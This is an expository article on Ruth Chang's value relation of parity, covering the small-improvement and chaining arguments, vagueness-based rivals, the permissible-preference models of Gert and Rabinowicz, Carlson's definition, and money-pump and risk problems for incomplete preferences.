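# Ruth Chang's parity: a fourth value relation and the case for incomplete preferences

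## What is parity, and how does Ruth Chang argue that it exists?

In the philosophy of value, parity is a relation between two things that are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang proposed it and makes her main argument for it in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Her examples compare a career in accounting with one in skydiving, an afternoon at a museum with a hike in the woods, and Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. In each pair, one item is better in some respects and the other in others, and no overall verdict seems to follow.

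Most philosophers who wrote about such hard cases took for granted what Chang calls the trichotomy thesis, that if two things are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. Anyone who accepts the thesis can explain a hard case in three ways. Mozart may be more creative than Michelangelo, or less, or equally creative, without anyone knowing which. If none of these is true, the two artists must be incomparable. Or "more creative" may be vague and this pair a borderline case, much as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald". Chang proposes giving up the thesis. If things can also be on a par, then showing that neither of two items is better and that they are not equal does not yet show that they are incomparable.

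### What it means to be comparable

Parity would be impossible by definition if "incomparable" simply meant "neither better, worse nor equally good". Chang answers this objection in a handbook chapter, *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, with a thought experiment about someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". He tastes two identical bowls of ice cream, finds neither more delicious, and declares them incomparable in deliciousness. He has missed that they are equally good. But this counts as a mistake only if the ordinary notion of comparability does not come with a fixed list of relations.

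Chang therefore defines two items as incomparable when no positive, basic relation of value holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how items stand to each other, while "not better than" describes only how they do not. The basic relations together cover every way of being comparable, and her definition leaves their number to be settled by argument. Philosophers do not use these terms consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two items "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, and "incomparable" only when no positive relation of value holds between them. In that vocabulary, items on a par are incommensurable but still comparable.

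Comparisons also need a respect in which to compare, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo at composing, at chess or at spelling, but he cannot be better full stop. A covering consideration may be just a list. "Goodness as a career" can stand for pay, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family life, even if no single value combines them. The requirement is meant to keep an argument to the same list throughout. It also sets aside trivial failures of comparison. Rotten eggs and the number nine do not compare for tastiness, but only because numbers are not things that could be tasty. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable, and no real choice ever requires comparing them.

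### Indifference and preferential gaps

A similar pattern appears in people's preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a lawyer and a job as a philosopher, and the law firm then raises its offer by $1,000. If she was indifferent between the two jobs, she now prefers law, because she would rather have the better-paid legal job than the original one. If she still has no preference after the raise, she was not indifferent. She has what Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, a doctoral thesis on value comparisons, calls a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

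An agent has complete preferences if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Chang takes standard decision theory to rest on the assumption that these are the only possible attitudes towards two options, and she thinks parity would show that assumption to be mistaken.

A preferential gap is a fact about an agent, while parity, if it exists, is a fact about the options. A person may have a gap because she judges two jobs to be on a par, because she judges them incomparable, or because she cannot tell how they compare. So preferential gaps do not by themselves establish that parity exists.

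### The small-improvement argument

Chang argues for parity by elimination. She tries to show that for some pairs none of the three familiar relations holds, next that some of these pairs are comparable all the same, and last that vagueness does not explain the cases away. For the opening stage she takes over what she calls the small-improvement argument. Let A be a particular career as a corporate lawyer and B a particular career as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better with respect to goodness as a career. Let A+ be the same legal career with an extra $1,000. Then:

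1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally as good as B.

The first premise rules out "better" and "worse", and the other two together rule out equality. If A and B were exactly equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, just as a stick longer than one of two equal sticks is longer than both. A+ is better than A, so it would have to be better than B, but by the third premise it is not. The third premise is plausible because $1,000 seems far too little to decide between two such different lives.

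Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner suggested to Chang that the covering consideration might change partway through the argument, because the money might make A+ a better *legal* career but not a better career. She replies with a version of the argument that compares only legal careers. Perhaps neither a career in public interest law nor one in corporate law is the better legal career, and an extra $1,000 for the public interest lawyer need not change that.

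The reasoning predates Chang's use of it and began as an argument about preferences. Chang credits Ronald de Sousa, who framed it in terms of preference and indifference in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it further back, to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and attributed to Howard Raiffa. In 1986, Joseph Raz applied the argument to judgments of value instead of attitudes. His example was a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and he concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the same reasoning to conflicting moral requirements.

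Chang accepts Raz's argument through line 4 but not his conclusion. Line 4 does not mention incomparability, so the conclusion needs the trichotomy thesis as a further premise. If Chang is right, the argument many took to be the best case for incomparability establishes less than they thought.

### The objection from ignorance

In 1989, Donald Regan questioned how anyone could be sure of the first and third premises of Raz's argument. The argument works best for items that are very unlike each other, which are also the items people find hardest to judge. Perhaps one career is slightly better, and the only rational verdict is that we do not know which.

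Chang replies with a case that ignorance does not seem to explain. You taste a cup of sharp, full-bodied coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, yet you judge that it would not taste better than the coffee. The question is only how the drinks taste to you, and you have tasted both, so there seems to be no further fact you could be missing. When Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before one got to the tea, Chang offered the example of two dresses hanging side by side.

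Andersson doubts that this authority over one's own tastes is secure. Many drinks could be lined up so that nobody can tell any drink from the next, although the drinks at the two ends may taste quite different and one may be clearly better. If drinks that taste the same to you are equally good to you, each drink is as good as the next. "Equally tasty to me" would then differ from ordinary equality, where if A equals B and B equals C, A equals C. Counting differences too small to notice avoids this problem, but then people can be wrong about what tastes better to them. Chang concedes that such errors happen and points out that coffee and tea differ in ways anyone can taste. Andersson answers that hidden differences might still affect how the drinks compare. That is possible, but it is a general doubt about taste and gives no reason to think the drinker has made a mistake in this case.

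Chang also sets out a more damaging response, which accepts her coffee and tea example but denies that anything follows for careers, lives or just institutions, because nobody has first-person authority over those comparisons. This concession is enough for the opening stage of her argument, which needs only some pairs outside the trichotomy, but it would confine parity to trivial matters. To widen the scope, she describes an appointments committee that compares the philosophical talent shown in the writings of two candidates, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, consult experts around the world, argue at length and conclude that neither has shown more talent. She argues that they have positive evidence for this verdict, rather than just a lack of evidence for another. Anyone who insists that one candidate must be ahead, or that they tie exactly, has to explain why careful people get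 such comparisons wrong so regularly.

Her other reply does not rely on judgments about particular cases. It starts with two very different careers, X and Y. Adding enough dollars to the salary of X makes it better than Y, and subtracting enough makes it worse. The argument assumes only that a one-dollar change cannot take a career from worse than Y to better than Y. Then at some salary there must be a version of X, called X\*, that is neither better nor worse than Y. If X\* and Y were equally good, X\* with fifty cents more would be better than Y, and X\* with fifty cents less would be worse. But these two versions differ by only one dollar, which contradicts the assumption. So X\* and Y are not equally good either.

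Defenders of the ignorance view can still deny the assumption. They must then hold that at some unknown salary, one extra dollar turns the worse career into the better one. This position is coherent but rather uncomfortable. The ignorance view still attracts philosophers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 defence by Forrester. Others, including John Broome, hold that in the middle of the scale it is indeterminate whether X is better than Y. Chang opposes that view on separate grounds.

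### The chaining argument

If the small-improvement argument succeeds for Mozart and Michelangelo, neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative. Chang uses the chaining argument to argue that they are still comparable. She imagines slightly reducing one of the qualities that make Michelangelo creative, while leaving everything else about him unchanged. She repeats this, perhaps with a different quality, until she reaches a very bad sculptor, whom she names Talentlessi. Talentlessi is clearly comparable with Mozart, since he is far less creative.

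Each step back up the series, starting with the one from Talentlessi to his neighbour, is a slight improvement in one respect. According to Chang's key principle, when two items are very different in value, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is also comparable with Talentlessi's neighbour, then with the next sculptor, and eventually with Michelangelo. By hypothesis, none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so they must be comparable by a fourth, which Chang calls parity.

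The argument needs fewer assumptions than it may seem to. It does not assume that if one thing is comparable with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is comparable with the third. That assumption would have let Chang go from Mozart to Talentlessi to Michelangelo in two steps, but it is controversial. The argument also does not require each sculptor to be less creative overall than the one before. Losing a little of one good quality may even make a sculptor more creative overall, and the argument would still work.

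The argument requires that such a series exist, but a long run of small changes sometimes brings in something new. If a lawyer's salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point he joins the rich, which may itself make his career better or worse. From then on, the changes are no longer in one respect only, so the principle does not cover them. Chang responds that she needs only one series in which every change is in a single respect, and that the sculptor example provides it.

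Chang defends the principle mainly on the grounds that it is hard to believe that a slight change to one quality of one career could make it incomparable with another career when the two were comparable before. She adds that comparable items have some evaluative difference between them, even if that difference is zero, while incomparable items have none. To make comparable items incomparable, a slight change would therefore have to eliminate the difference altogether, rather than reduce it to zero.

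Chang acknowledges, however, that the principle has exceptions. Many economists from the 1930s onwards held that one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's. They could still compare whole states of affairs by a Pareto rule. Under this rule, one state is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off, two states are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and all other pairs of states are incomparable. Suppose (10, 9) describes a state in which your well-being is 10 and mine is 9. The state (10, 10) is better, because I am better off and you are no worse off. But lowering your well-being in that better state by one unit gives (9, 10), which is incomparable with (10, 9) because you do better in one and I do better in the other, so a small change in one respect has made two comparable states incomparable.

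Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases in which the relevant respects can be balanced against one another, as a high salary can be balanced against pleasant surroundings. Where a rule like Pareto's governs the comparison, she allows that there may be real incomparability. The restriction is reasonable, but someone who believes that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable may well believe it because musical and sculptural creativity cannot be balanced. Chang replies that no general rule seems to make the two artists incomparable and that one has to look case by case, but this does not show that the two kinds of creativity can be balanced.

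### Is the chaining argument a sorites?

The step-by-step form of Chang's argument also raises the suspicion that it is a sorites. A sorites (from the Greek word for a heap) is an argument that reaches an absurd conclusion by many tiny steps, each of which seems harmless. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, uses the example of wealth. Someone with £1 is not rich, and if someone is not rich, one more pound will not make him rich. It seems to follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. This argument fails because "rich" is vague. There is no exact sum at which wealth begins, so each step seems safe even though the steps together lead to a false conclusion. Mathematicians can soundly reason in the same way about whole numbers because "is a whole number" is not vague. Whether Chang's argument has the same fault as the one about wealth depends on whether "comparable with Mozart" is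 more like "rich" or more like "whole number".

Chang gives two reasons for thinking that comparability is not vague. The first is that vague adjectives such as "bald" apply in degrees, whereas two things are either comparable or not. She admits that this may not be decisive. The second is that if Michelangelo is definitely not better than Mozart, not worse and not equal, it can be indeterminate whether the two are comparable only if some other relation neither clearly holds nor clearly fails to hold between them. Anyone who accepts that there is another such relation accepts that parity is possible.

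That seems right for Michelangelo, but Elson argues that the vagueness may lie elsewhere. A philosopher could say that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, that Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, and that the boundary between incomparable and worse is vague. For some sculptors in the series, it would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false that they are worse than Mozart. Since one of the three familiar relations has not definitely failed for these sculptors, their unclear status does not require a fourth relation, and Chang's argument about Michelangelo does not apply to them. It also does not help much that comparability is all-or-nothing, because if "worse than Mozart" has a vague boundary, "comparable with Mozart" can have one in the same place.

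This view also explains why Chang's principle is appealing. If the boundary is blurred, no single small improvement will seem enough to move a sculptor across it, just as no single pound seems enough to make a man rich. People would then find the principle compelling even if it were false.

If the boundary is instead sharp, so that one particular improvement turns a sculptor from worse than Mozart into incomparable with him, then the chaining argument is not a sorites. But its key principle denies that any such improvement exists, and Elson objects that people who believe in a sharp boundary have been given no reason to accept the principle. Chang would presumably reply that the principle's intuitive force is the reason, but vagueness explains the same intuition at least as well.

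Elson claims only to have shown that someone who believes in incomparability can reject the chaining argument without difficulty. He has not shown that parity does not exist, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. In the case of wealth, we know independently that the conclusion is false, since a millionaire is rich, but nobody knows in that way that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

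Henrik Andersson's objection, published in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) and restated in his thesis, would stand even if there were no vagueness. He suggests that every difference between two items consists of a finite number of small differences in single respects. Any item is trivially comparable with itself. Suppose we change one copy of it little by little until it becomes some other item. If small changes never bring about incomparability, the original and the new item are comparable. The principle would thus make everything comparable with everything else, apart from cases governed by a rule like Pareto's, and the Talentlessi example would be unnecessary. Andersson concludes that Chang has assumed what she set out to prove.

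Chang states the principle only for very different items, and Andersson drops that qualification. He thinks this is harmless because incomparability is even less likely between similar things, and he seems right. Chang might not have minded that incomparability nearly disappears, since she had argued in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and practical reason* (1997), that no two bearers of value are incomparable. But she offers little support for the principle beyond its intuitive appeal, and an opponent who thinks incomparability is common will find it no easier to accept than the conclusion.

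If some differences do not break down into small steps, Andersson can still raise a weaker objection. Talentlessi must be both worse than Mozart and reachable from Michelangelo by small changes. We can describe a sculptor who meets either condition, but nothing guarantees that one sculptor meets both. This objection seems to demand too much. If we gradually remove enough of Michelangelo's skill and invention, we end up with an incompetent sculptor, and it would be strange to deny that he is less creative than Mozart.

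## Can the hard cases be explained without a new basic relation?

John Broome thinks the hard cases can be explained by vagueness, which nearly everyone already accepts. In his view, a hard comparison is a borderline case of "better than", which leaves nothing for parity to explain. He argued for this in 1997 and restated it in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz.

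Broome holds one option fixed and compares it with better and better versions of another. As in Chang's argument about salaries, a legal career can go from definitely worse than a philosophical one to definitely better as the pay rises. If Chang is right, there is a zone in between where the legal career is definitely not better, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good. Broome denies that this zone exists and thinks that in the middle it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the legal career is better.

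To explain "definitely", Broome uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at 10,000 hairs and another at 20,000. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Each sharpening of "better" fixes an exact salary at which the legal career becomes better than the philosophical one, so on every sharpening one of the three familiar relations holds. The trichotomy thesis therefore still holds, although for salaries in the middle range none of the three relations definitely holds. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first premise, because it is not definitely true that the legal career is neither better nor worse.

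### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument against the middle zone used what he calls the collapsing principle. For "better than", it says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome meant the principle to hold for every comparative, including "redder than" and "balder than". The idea is that X has been ruled out as the better of the two and Y has not, and this difference seems enough to make Y better.

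Now suppose that Chang's zone exists and that its upper edge is vague:

1. Some legal career just above the zone, L, is a borderline case: it is neither definitely better than the philosophical career nor definitely not better.
2. L pays more than the careers inside the zone, which are already definitely not worse than the philosophical career. So the philosophical career is definitely not better than L.
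3. By the collapsing principle, L is therefore definitely better than the philosophical career.
4. This contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning rules out a vague lower edge. The zone could exist only if both edges were sharp, so that one extra dollar took a legal career from definitely not better to definitely better. That is hard to believe, because "better" is a vague word. If the careers in the middle are borderline cases of both "better" and "worse", no contradiction arises, because the principle applies only when one career is definitely not better than the other, and here neither is.

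However, the principle is false. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014) gives a counterexample based on his own taste in holidays. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and beyond that he does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France would also have to be definitely not large.

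Gustafsson, in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), did not accept the counterexample, but Broome now does. If France were only borderline large, then on some sharpening it would not be large and would tie with Ireland, so it would not be definitely better. Broome adds that the example is contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Erik Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, proposed a weaker version whose conclusion is only that Y is better than X or equally good. Elson's example does not refute this version, which still rules out the zone, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the original principle but concedes that the debate may be in a stalemate until someone finds a better argument for that principle.

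Broome's restatement therefore relies on other considerations. One is that the middle of the scale seems graded. As the lawyer's salary rises, the legal career seems to come closer to being better than the philosophical one. Vagueness explains this, since at a higher salary the legal career is better on more of the sharpenings. In Chang's zone, every legal career stands in the same relation to the philosophical one, however much it pays. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive and gives more weight to a puzzle about people who choose twice and end up with less than they could have had. So he now claims only that vagueness explains the cases better, not that he can prove the zone impossible.

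### Can a coin flip settle a hard case?

Chang asks what it would take to settle a borderline case and a hard case, rather than attacking the collapsing principle directly. Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles, "bald" and "not bald", and nothing else depends on how he does it. He knows everything about Herbert's hair and sees that Herbert is a borderline case. Jack may as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack do not really disagree about anything. Now suppose Jack must decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. A coin flip does not settle this question, and if Jill decides the other way, each of them can give reasons against the other's verdict. Chang calls the question that remains open after the coin flip a "resolutional remainder", and she concludes that hard cases are not borderline cases.

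A defender of vagueness might answer that words like "creative" are always open to argument, even in borderline cases. Chang replies that every existing account of vagueness lets us settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so this defender would need a new account. Another answer is that the different ways of making "more creative" precise are different weightings of originality, skill and so on, and that Jack and Jill have picked different weightings. Chang points out that people also argue about the weightings, and not arbitrarily.

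Chang's own chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection extends this argument to theories that locate vagueness in the world instead of in language. She also denies that the remainder is a feeling of unease about important decisions, because a teacher who flips a coin over which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful has not settled the matter, although little depends on it. Some evaluative words do have ordinary borderline cases. If someone adds perfume drop by drop to a pile of excrement, there is no exact drop at which it stops smelling disgusting, and we may draw the line where we like. She also adds a new argument, that vagueness would forbid some series of choices she considers rational.

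The perfume example strengthens Chang's case because it shows that we can sometimes settle arbitrarily whether an evaluative term applies. But it involves very similar items on a single scale, whereas Mozart and Michelangelo differ in many ways. A defender of vagueness can say that people keep arguing about the two artists because they care which weighting we adopt, while nobody cares in this way where baldness begins. Chang has shown that hard cases do not behave like the standard examples of vagueness, but some other kind of vagueness might behave as they do. If one does, we do not need parity to explain them.

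### Ranges of permissible preference

Joshua Gert agreed with Chang in 2004 that her cases involve neither ignorance nor vagueness, but he thought the three familiar relations were enough to describe them. He proposed that "x is better than y" means that it would be a mistake not to prefer x. Often no preference is required, and two equally well-informed people may rationally prefer different things. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) traces the idea that value consists in what it is fitting to favour back at least to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. Gert added a distinction between preferences that reason requires and those it merely permits.

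Gert gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference. Under his Range Rule, x is better than y if and only if the lowest strength permitted for x is greater than the highest permitted for y. If x's range is 10 to 40 and y's is 5 to 9, x is better. If y's range is instead 5 to 30, the ranges overlap, and a rational person could prefer either.

Rabinowicz showed that the Range Rule fails for four holidays: a trip to Australia, a trip to South Africa, and each trip with a $100 bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it, but the bonus is too small to make the trip to either country better than the plain trip to the other. By the Range Rule, the bottom of the range for Australia with the bonus must lie above the top of the range for plain Australia, and the same must hold for South Africa. If the top of the range for plain Australia is at least as high as the top for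 plain South Africa, then the whole range for Australia with the bonus lies above the range for plain South Africa, so Australia with the bonus is better. If the top for plain South Africa is at least as high, then South Africa with the bonus is better than plain Australia. At least one of these must be the case, and either contradicts the example.

The rule absurdly requires the weakest permissible preference for a trip with a $100 bonus to be stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the same trip without it. More plausibly, the range would be something like 11 to 31 with the bonus and 10 to 30 without it. We could then say that one option is better than another when its range is higher at both ends. But the model would still allow someone to have a preference of strength 25 for the trip without the bonus and 15 for the trip with it, and so to prefer the worse trip.

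Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, also refuted the Range Rule and found a further problem for ranges. She argued that, on a few reasonable assumptions, only one rule leaves room for parity. That rule counts x as better than y if neither end of x's range is lower than the corresponding end of y's and the ranges are not identical. It counts two items as on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for tastiness, with ranges of 4 to 6, 3 to 7 and 2 to 8. Any drink better than both apple and pineapple juice must have a range that starts at 4 or higher and ends at 8 or higher, so it must also be better than orange juice. Yet a mixture of apple and pineapple might well be better than either alone without being better than orange juice, which tastes quite different. Changing the numbers does not help, because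 the same problem always arises for the juice with the middle range.

Even a working model of this kind would not have eliminated parity. Gert also defined "better" and "equally good" in terms of permissible preference, so parity would be no more derivative than they are. Chang compares this with colour. If we can define every colour by wavelengths of light, red is still a colour in the same sense as blue. In 2015 Gert published an improved range model and described his view, Chang's and Rabinowicz's as reinforcing one another.

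### Permissible orderings

Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea and drops the separate ranges. He considers the set of permissible preference orderings, each of which covers all the items at once. The value relations then follow:

- x is better than y if every permissible ordering ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- x and y are on a par if one permissible ordering ranks x above y and another ranks y above x.
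- x and y are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a preferential gap between them.

Two permissible orderings are enough for the four holidays:

| Rank | First ordering | Second ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia with $100 | South Africa with $100 |
| 2 | Australia | South Africa |
| 3 | South Africa with $100 | Australia with $100 |
| 4 | South Africa | Australia |

Both orderings rank each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it, so the bonus makes each trip better. They differ on every comparison between Australia and South Africa, so all those pairs are on a par. No permissible ordering combines a strong preference for a plain trip with a weak one for the same trip plus the bonus.

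The model allows many more than four relations. Towards any two items x and y, a person can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap. Each of these attitudes is either permissible or not, which gives sixteen combinations. Rabinowicz excludes the one in which nothing is permissible, leaving fifteen. In one of these, only preferring x and being indifferent are permissible. He says that x is then at least as good as y, although it is neither better nor equally good. Four of the fifteen count as parity because both preferences are permissible; they differ in whether indifference and gaps are too. Some of the fifteen may never occur. One might think, for instance, that if both preferences are permissible, indifference must be too. David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Rabinowicz a counterexample: one may prefer analytic to continental philosophy or the reverse, but it seems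 irrational for anyone who knows both to be indifferent.

On this account, someone can recognise that two careers are on a par and still prefer one of them. Critics object that preferring something already involves judging it better (discussed in Rossi 2017, *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements Objection*). If they are right, Rabinowicz's definition of "better" is circular. The account would also permit judging Mozart better than Michelangelo when the two are on a par, even though that judgment would be false.

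Rabinowicz answers that a preference is a disposition to choose, not a judgment. People do seem able to prefer law to philosophy without thinking it the better career. But he also requires the choice to be deliberate and based on reasons, and someone who decides that the reasons for law outweigh the others comes close to judging it better. In *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz conceded that the model was open to objections and changed his account of preference. On the new account, to prefer Mozart to Michelangelo is to favour him to a greater degree. This is an improvement, since a person can admire one artist more than another without ranking them. The model still specifies which combinations of degrees are permissible across all the items, so it still avoids the problem with separate ranges.

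Rabinowicz's account explains what parity is and does not do away with it, though in his account neither parity nor "better than" is basic. Chang still rejects the account because she thinks that how two things compare is separate from how we should respond to them. Rabinowicz also admits a weakness. Many would call it a conceptual truth that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In his model, this depends on a similar rule for permissible preferences, which is less certain.

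### Defining parity by betterness

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, tries to define parity without mentioning preferences. He finds Chang's description obscure. She says that items on a par differ in value by some amount, but the difference does not favour either of them, much as London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart without those miles being "northerly". Carlson objects that goodness belongs to single things, so one career can have more of it than another, whereas distance belongs to pairs of places.

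He defines parity in two steps. First, a is almost better than b if a is not better than b, but either everything better than a is also better than b, or everything worse than b is also worse than a. Second, two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third item is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other. Suppose we improve the legal career until any further improvement would make it better than the philosophical career. The improved career is better than the original legal career and almost better than the philosophical one, so the original legal career and the philosophical career are on a par.

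Rabinowicz describes a case in which the two accounts differ. There are only three items, x, y and z, and the only betterness relation among them is that z is better than x. Nothing is better than z, so everything better than z is trivially also better than y. Hence z is almost better than y, and by Carlson's definition x and y are on a par. But it may be impermissible either to prefer one of x and y or to be indifferent between them, in which case Rabinowicz counts them as incomparable. Carlson can reply that his definition is meant to cover all possible bearers of a given kind of value, not just three, but the case still shows that the two definitions do not mean the same thing.

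A more serious difficulty is that Carlson needs a strengthened form of the chaining argument to show that items meeting his definition are comparable. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept every fact about what is better than what and still call the items incomparable. So Carlson claims only that parity can be defined this way if it exists roughly as Chang describes it. He published a later version of the proposal as *Parity Demystified* in 2010.

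If the definition succeeds, the facts about betterness settle which things are on a par, and in that sense parity is not basic. The same may be true of equality, since two things are arguably equally good whenever exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse. Chang would add that a description can pick out the right cases of a relation without explaining what the relation is. We could pick out red things as those that are not blue, green, orange and so on, but that is not what being red is.

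## How should one choose between options that are on a par?

Someone who chooses once between a legal career and a philosophical career that are on a par makes no mistake by taking either. The same would be true if the careers were equally good or incomparable, but Chang thinks parity still makes a practical difference. In her view, people can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. If most hard cases involve parity and not incomparability, people can justify many choices that otherwise seemed impossible to justify.

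In her 2005 article on interval value, Chang distinguished three senses in which either of two options may be "rationally permissible". If they are equally good, either is permissible regardless of one's other choices. If they are incomparable, either is permissible only in the sense that there is no correct answer to get wrong. If they are on a par, either is permissible when the choice is considered alone, but a person's other choices can rule one out. Chang concluded that parity has a practical role that neither equality nor incomparability can fill.

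Martijn Boot doubts this. In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (2008), he calls a choice completely justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable, someone who picks one can say only that it is not worse than the other, and the reasons for it do not outweigh the reasons against it. Boot also notes that Chang calls a choice between incomparable options permissible, then writes two pages later that there is no answer to whether it is permissible.

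Boot seems to be right about single choices. He thinks the gap in justification matters little for careers, because people usually manage to decide and the decision becomes part of who they are. The gap troubles him more when a government must choose between economic growth and the environment, because the government cannot tell the losing side that the reasons against them were stronger.

### Series of choices

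Chang's case for a distinctive role depends on what happens when someone chooses more than once. In the earlier example, the legal career A and its better-paid version A+ are both on a par with the philosophical career B.

1. A woman has A+, and someone offers her B in exchange. The two are on a par, so she may accept.
2. She now has B, and someone offers her A. These are also on a par, so she may accept again.
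3. She ends up with A, although she began with A+, which is better.

This is a money pump. She would presumably pay a small fee to get from A back to A+, and then the trades could start again.

However, nothing forces her to trade. Someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, prefers what he would get at every swap, so he can refuse only by acting against his preferences. The woman has a preferential gap at each step and may just as well refuse. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay about agents with incomplete preferences, withdraws an earlier claim by one of its authors that such an agent need not be exploitable. The example was someone who keeps whichever pizza he already has, anchovy or mushroom. Refusing every swap can also mean missing a sure improvement, as it would if the woman had A and could exchange it for B and then B for A+.

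In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to make the pump work even though the trades are optional. He calls a money pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences require every step, and the one above is not forcing. He therefore assumes that a series of choices leading to a sure loss cannot be rationally permissible at every step, so it is enough that the woman *may* make both swaps. He also assumes that what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what one can still reach from there, not on how one got there. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Tomi Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

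Chang rejects the assumption that past choices are irrelevant. Once the woman has given up A+ for B, she may no longer exchange B for A, though she could have if she had never had A+. Gert also said that a rational agent would avoid being pumped, but Chang objects that he added this as a separate rule. She thinks it is part of what it means to value things as on a par.

This has the odd consequence that two people with the same options may have to choose differently. Suppose two women both have job B. One gave up A+ for it, and the other could find no other job. If both are now offered A, only the first must refuse. Gustafsson could add that A+ is gone and that refusing A will not bring it back. But by refusing, the first woman can still avoid ending up with something worse than she had, and the second has no such loss to avoid. It does not seem strange to judge someone's choices together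 when together they waste $1,000.

The restriction helps parity less than Chang hoped because, as Boot points out, people who believe in incomparability can adopt it too. Chang concedes that incomparable options can also give rise to a pump, but replies that with parity the trouble comes from two correct verdicts that both options are permissible, whereas with incomparability it comes from the lack of any verdict. Boot cannot see what practical difference this makes, and it is hard to find one.

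Someone who knows that both offers are coming can also protect herself by planning. She can end with A+, B or A, and she rules out A because it is worse than A+. She then chooses a plan that ends with A+ or B and keeps to it. She loses nothing by her own standards in keeping to it, because when she has B and is offered A, she does not prefer A. The usual objection to such planning, that the agent will at some point have to act against her current preferences, therefore has little force here. If the second offer comes as a surprise, planning does not help, and she has to remember what she turned down and refuse anything worse, which is Chang's restriction again. Sami Petersen has proved theorems about rules of this kind, which matter for AI agents.

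In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, a lecture published in 2022, Chang remarks that it is sometimes acceptable to be pumped. This is plausible if time passes between the trades. A lawyer who spends ten years as a philosopher and then returns to law on slightly lower pay may not have lost anything overall, because she has had ten years of philosophy. Chang's remark is much less plausible if both trades happen in one afternoon.

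### Choices under risk

In *Take the sugar* (2010), Caspar Hare describes a problem that arises with only one choice, for someone with a preferential gap between two items. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, your gap is between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. You must take one of two boxes, and a fair coin determines which career you get.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Lawyer | Poet |
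| Improved box | Poet with $1 more | Lawyer with $1 more |

Each box offers an even chance of either career, and the improved box pays a dollar more whichever career you get, which seems to be a decisive reason to take it. This reasoning relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that, roughly, you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Under this principle, it matters how likely each career is, but not whether it comes with heads or tails. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* calls the view that one should take the option with the best prospects "Prospectism" and reports that Hare cautiously sided with it.

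The opposing argument compares what the two boxes hold once the coin has landed. If it lands heads, you compare being a lawyer with being a slightly better-paid poet. If it lands tails, you compare being a poet with being a slightly better-paid lawyer. You do not prefer the second option in either case, so you know in advance that you will not prefer what is in the improved box to what is in the plain one. In 2014 Miriam Schoenfield, and separately Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, argued that you are therefore not required to take the improved box, though they do not say that you should avoid it.

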